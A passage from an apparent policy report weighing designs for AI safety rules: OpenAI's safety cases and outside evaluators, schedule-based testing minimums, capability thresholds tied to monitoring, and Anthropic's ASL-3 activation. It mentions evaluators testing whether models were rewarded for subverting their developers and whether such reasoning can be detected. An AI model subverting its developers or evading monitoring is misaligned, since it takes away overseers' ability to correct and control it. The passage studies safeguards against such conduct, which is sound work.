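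OpenAI moved quickly, saying by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. Four outside evaluators, engaged two days earlier, will complement the cases. One, Apollo Research, will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about doing so. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they would not have the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. He had earlier judged that the safety-case plan might not be enough, but would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

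A company can quickly impose a demanding requirement on itself after a serious incident. OpenAI did so without having to negotiate with competitors or wait for a legislature, and it can relax the requirement just as quickly.

### Mixed designs

A rule-maker can combine the two approaches, for example by setting out all the requirements at the start and giving each a fixed date. Developers can then hire staff or build tools in advance, and nobody has to win a new political argument for each step. The AI Act works roughly this way, but its postponement and the railways' missed deadlines show that dates can slip when a duty depends on something unfinished. Duties that a company can meet alone, such as reporting incidents, could therefore come first, and outside evaluation could follow once there are enough evaluators.

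A second design raises a minimum on a schedule. Suppose a law required five working days of safety testing for each major release in 2027, 10 in 2028 and 20 in 2029. Harrow Lane AI already tests for five days, so it could comply immediately and would have two years to prepare for 20. Five days could not easily become the permanent limit, because the same law would already require more in later years. But a schedule fixed in 2027 might be too slow if models improved faster than expected. The number of days is also a poor measure of the tests' quality.

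The third design links duties to capability, so that faster progress brings stricter requirements sooner. OpenAI asked Congress for national rules of this kind in September 2026. On 30 November it proposed shared limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

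Such a rule needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

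Anthropic's experience points to two further problems. A developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it has a reason to say that the model has not. A rule could address both by applying the stricter duties unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold, preferably with tests by outsiders. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Under such a rule, companies will sometimes pay for safeguards that a model did not need.

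A capability threshold can also trigger several safeguards at once. In the three-route example, a developer could add measures against accidents one by one, but would have to close all three routes before releasing a model that would be useful to attackers.
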